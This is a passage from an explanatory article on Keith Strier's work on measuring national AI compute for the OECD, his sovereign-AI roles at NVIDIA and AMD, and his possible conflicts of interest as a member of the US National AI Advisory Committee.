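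He said governments could not answer, partly because officials had focused on data and algorithms and paid less attention to hardware. Compute is also hard to count, because people get it from their own data centres, rented cloud services or a single workstation. Governments were spending on AI anyway, and Strier put their AI budgets at "billions to hundreds of billions per country", without giving a source.

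Strier wrote that there was no consensus on whether a country should count compute as domestic if a foreign company owns it or if it sits in another country. For example, if an American company owns a data centre in Brazil and rents it to customers in Argentina, the machines could reasonably count as American, Brazilian or Argentine.

He also doubted that a government could simply add up the performance of its machines, since the usual benchmarks measure performance under strict conditions. The group could instead sort AI systems into broad classes and count how many a country had in each, which would be less precise but easier for officials to use. The count would leave out phones, cars and other devices at first, although Strier cited a prediction that 80% of AI compute would move to them within a few years.

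Whether a country has enough compute is a harder question, because the answer depends on what the country wants to do. Strier's examples included supporting national science, detecting cyberattacks on infrastructure, responding to natural disasters and attracting startups. A government would have to estimate the demand from each before it could learn much from a count of its processors.

Jack Clark, who had been policy director at OpenAI and was joining the group, also argued for measuring compute. He told VentureBeat that it would be difficult to build policy around electricity or oil if nobody measured them. Researchers had recently found a growing gap in compute between elite universities and the rest, and Strier expected the same gap to open between countries.

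In the note, Strier described a "hybrid" strategy as increasingly common. Under it, a government invests in infrastructure at home to keep control and also works with commercial cloud companies to get newer technology and give more people access. NVIDIA could sell processors for both the domestic infrastructure and the commercial clouds.

### The OECD's blueprint

The group's main product was the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). It begins with a stronger version of Strier's complaint, that no country had enough data on its AI compute or a specific plan for it. The compute needed to train modern AI systems had grown hundreds of thousands of times since 2012, and the OECD warned that an uneven supply could widen economic divides.

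The OECD advised governments to plan along three dimensions:

- *Capacity* covers how much compute is available and how much of it people use. A supercomputer that stands idle half the time adds less than its size suggests.
- *Effectiveness* covers people, policy, innovation and access. A country may own good machines but lack the engineers to run them, or have no fair way for a small company to get time on them.
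- *Resilience* covers security, sovereignty and sustainability. A government has to consider whether it could lose access in a dispute with another country, for example, and whether it can supply the electricity.

The blueprint is a planning guide, and the OECD did not use it to rank countries or tell them how many processors to buy. The OECD also listed what was still missing, including separate measurements for AI and general-purpose computing and better information on supply chains.

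Strier deserves some of the credit for the blueprint, but it is not his own text. NVIDIA's *Keith Strier*, a company biography, credits him with "leading development" of it. According to the OECD's acknowledgements, staff member Celine Caira led the drafting, and the researcher Lennart Heim contributed. Strier was then a co-chair with Clark and Tamsin Heath, a British official.

Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, was also a member of NAIAC, so two of the committee's founding members had led the OECD's work on national compute. Either could have brought its ideas to the committee. American officials had already heard those ideas, as the OECD thanked Lynne Parker and Manish Parashar, who had both co-chaired the NAIRR Task Force, for their contributions.

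The OECD has since made some progress on measurement. For *The geography of AI compute*, it worked with researchers from Oxford University Innovation on a way to map the public cloud, which is computing that anyone can rent from a commercial provider. VentureBeat had reported in 2021 that the group would leave the public cloud out. The public cloud turned out to be easier to measure than private or government machines, because providers publish where their data centres are and which processors they offer there.

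In a 2023 pilot study, the researchers found 187 cloud regions (clusters of data centres) run by six providers in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had public cloud compute suitable for training advanced AI systems, and four more had compute suitable only for running them. The other 21 of the 38 members had neither. The method records which types of processor are available in a place but not how many, so it still can't answer the first of Strier's questions.

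### Sovereign AI at NVIDIA and AMD

Strier also had a commercial interest in national computing capacity. At NVIDIA he was responsible for "strategic and commercial engagements with foreign governments", according to the company's biography. His article for its blog, "What Is Sovereign AI?", opens by pointing out that nations have long invested in domestic infrastructure to help their economies and control their own data. AMD's *More About Keith* credits him with building NVIDIA's "sovereign AI business". When AMD hired him, it made him responsible for AI business with governments and companies worldwide.

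This doesn't make the argument wrong, since a finance ministry would want to know what computing capacity a country already has before paying for more. But a measurement programme could make a country look short of capacity when it can easily rent what it needs from abroad. A minister who sees a low ranking may then want to buy processors the country doesn't need, a mistake that a supplier has less reason to worry about than the taxpayer does.

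His later statements for AMD keep the main argument and add one about suppliers. CES's *Keith Strier* lists him for a session that AMD presented at the technology show on 8 January 2026, "AI as Infrastructure: A New Competitive Frontier for Nations". An ExecutiveBiz article from before late April 2026 reported on his speech at a summit for government contractors. He said countries must invest quickly in AI infrastructure with open architectures and a diverse range of chip suppliers to stay competitive in security, science and the economy.

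Depending on one supplier is risky for a government, and NAIAC had given a similar warning about the NAIRR. The advice also suits AMD, which gains when NVIDIA's customers look for a second source. Strier made both appearances after his term on NAIAC had ended, so they don't show what he told the committee.

### His recorded remarks on the committee

Strier's recorded contribution to discussion came at the public meeting of 22 February 2024, after the panel on Latin America and the Caribbean. According to the NAIAC minutes, he said much of the world faced many barriers to technology in general as well as to AI. He suggested that the State Department's AI Connect programme and its six regional technology offices, including one in São Paulo, might help. He also mentioned the department's new science and technology adviser, Patricia Gruber. Victoria Espinel replied that the panel had wanted AI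 Connect to be more robust and its output easier to act on.

The remark fits his interest in other countries' infrastructure, but in the summary, at least, he did not call for measuring compute or building sovereign facilities. Llorens of Microsoft was the member who brought up the NAIRR that day, asking the committee to consider its scope. The AI Futures group, which did not include Strier, was planning work on how AI and its hardware would develop together.

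A question asked after the panel at the same meeting was closer to Strier's subject. Someone observed that AI depends on many types of infrastructure and asked what part the US should play in building it abroad. The minutes attribute this only to "members", so it could have been Strier, Clark or anyone else in the room.

The available records of other meetings don't settle whether Strier argued for national computing capacity on the committee. NIST posted a recording of the October 2022 meeting but no transcript (NIST, *October 2022 National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) Meeting*, 2022). NAIAC held ten meetings in 2023, but no remark by Strier from any of them has been found. The committee held three days of public sessions in July 2024, and he is not among the six members listed for the second day in NAIAC's *Listening Session Minutes* (2024). It met again on 22 July,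 and six months later its archived web page still listed a summary of that meeting as forthcoming (NAIAC, 2025). Strier may well have talked about compute in one of the recorded meetings or in a working group.

He could also have made his case in the Year 1 report's addendum of personal views. Four members wrote a joint statement for it, but Strier did not write one.

If Strier did not make this argument on the committee, the reason may be that it was mainly for governments that lacked compute and did not know how much they needed. The American problem was researchers' access to compute, and the NAIRR Task Force was already working on that when NAIAC first met.

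### The question from NVIDIA

The clearest statement of Strier's position in NAIAC's records came from a colleague, Landon Davidson, a manager in NVIDIA's AI Nations and public sector unit. On 28 April 2022, when he registered for the committee's first meeting, Davidson asked how much the committee would discuss national AI infrastructure that was "hybrid: commercial cloud + sovereign infrastructure" (NIST, *Public Questions and Comments Received During Online Registration*, 2022).

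Davidson said people emphasised data and algorithms, but a country also needed compute to support its goals. He called compute "a specialized stack of hardware and software" and complained that people almost assumed it would be in the public cloud. Strier had described compute in nearly the same way in his OECD note, and had made the same points about neglected hardware and hybrid strategies.

The similarity shows that the two men shared a position, which is unsurprising since Strier led AI Nations, but not that Strier wrote the question or asked Davidson to send it. Two other NVIDIA employees submitted questions, one about guidance for the committee's work and the other about aligning AI laws internationally. NIST published the questions without answers.

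In its Year 1 report, NAIAC thanked Davidson among the people whose support had made its work possible. The OECD had also thanked him for his contribution to the blueprint. NAIAC did not explain what he had done, and it thanked staff from other members' organisations in the same list. Still, the acknowledgement suggests that NVIDIA gave the committee some staff help as well as Strier's time.

### The statement on existential risk

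In October 2023 the committee issued *On AI and Existential Risk*, which is two sentences long. The committee said that arguments about whether AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future should not distract from AI's existing risks or "crowd out" consideration of its benefits.

The statement doesn't carry Strier's name or any other member's, and NIST lists it among the committee's non-decisional documents. It would be a mistake to quote it as his opinion. It would also be a mistake to read it as a denial that AI poses an existential risk, since the committee took no position on how likely such a disaster was.

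### Conflicts of interest

If NAIAC persuaded the government to build a national computing facility, Strier's employer might profit by supplying the processors. Conflict-of-interest law allows for this to some extent.

NAIAC's members were special government employees, outside experts who serve the government part-time. A federal criminal statute bars them from taking a substantial personal part in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. Members with such a conflict must recuse themselves from both the discussion and the vote. The term "particular matter" covers a contract or a rule for one industry, but not broad policy aimed at a large and diverse group of people.

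The Office of Government Ethics also makes an exception for members of advisory committees. They may work on a matter "of general applicability", such as a regulation for a whole industry, even if their outside employer has an interest in it, as long as the matter has no special effect on that employer beyond its effect on others in the same class. Without the exception, a committee on AI could hardly include anyone who worked for an AI company.

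Strier would have had to stay out of a recommendation to buy NVIDIA's cloud service for the NAIRR. He could probably have taken part in a general recommendation to build the NAIRR, because every supplier could compete for the work. A proposal to spend a fixed sum on advanced AI processors would have been harder to classify, since NVIDIA sold most of them and would have gained far more than its competitors.

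The exception covers a member's job but not shares in the employer. Under a separate allowance, a member can work on a general matter while holding up to $25,000 in shares of any one affected company. A member with more must get a waiver or recuse themselves. Technology executives often receive much of their pay in shares, so shares could matter more than salary here, but there seems to be no public information on what Strier held or whether he had a waiver.

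NAIAC members sometimes recused themselves. At the February 2024 meeting, Llorens recused from a vote on making agencies disclose more of their use of common commercial AI products in law enforcement, and Howard recused from a separate vote on narrowing an exemption for sensitive police work. The minutes don't include their reasons. Strier voted on all four law enforcement papers that day and approved each "with edits".

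Strier is not known to have recused himself at any meeting. That is not evidence that he broke a rule. The committee's advice on compute was general, he was not in the group that drafted it, and the law did not require him to recuse himself just because his employer might benefit along with its competitors.

### The four members' objection

The joint statement in the Year 1 report came from Janet Haven of the research nonprofit Data & Society, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO labour federation, the law professor Frank Pasquale, and Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an AI company. The version reprinted in Data & Society's *Member Perspective* opens with the required disclaimer that the views were the four members' own.

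They welcomed many of the report's recommendations but thought the committee lacked a firm set of values. They had wanted to base its work on people's rights, following the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and didn't think it was enough for the report to refer to that document. The US, they wrote, should put "civil and human rights over corporate concerns". They wanted a data privacy law from Congress, public-interest audits of AI systems, and ways for people to obtain redress. They also asked the committee to pay more attention to low-paid workers whom algorithms hire, monitor and fire.

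The four objected to the committee's priorities. They did not mention Strier or accuse any member of a conflict of interest, and a member could share those priorities without breaking any ethics rule. They said AI companies had amassed compute, among other things, in "immense concentration", while Strier worried more about countries that had too little of it.

There is still a good case for having someone like Strier on the committee. He pointed out in his OECD note that officials have to make expensive decisions about compute, often without technical training. A supplier knows how soon a processor will be outdated, what software it needs and why a government project is likely to run late. Strier had also worked with dozens of governments and could compare their plans. For similar reasons, OECD staff approached AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC when they were setting up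 the compute group.

But the government can get a supplier's knowledge without giving the supplier a vote. NAIAC regularly invited outside experts to brief it, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, at the February 2024 meeting. People know that a witness from a company may be promoting its interests, and members can question the witness and then deliberate among themselves. A committee member who works for a supplier is more useful because he can correct technical mistakes throughout the drafting, but he also has more chances to steer the advice. When the minutes leave out who said what, the public has little way to tell whether he was correcting mistakes or steering the advice.
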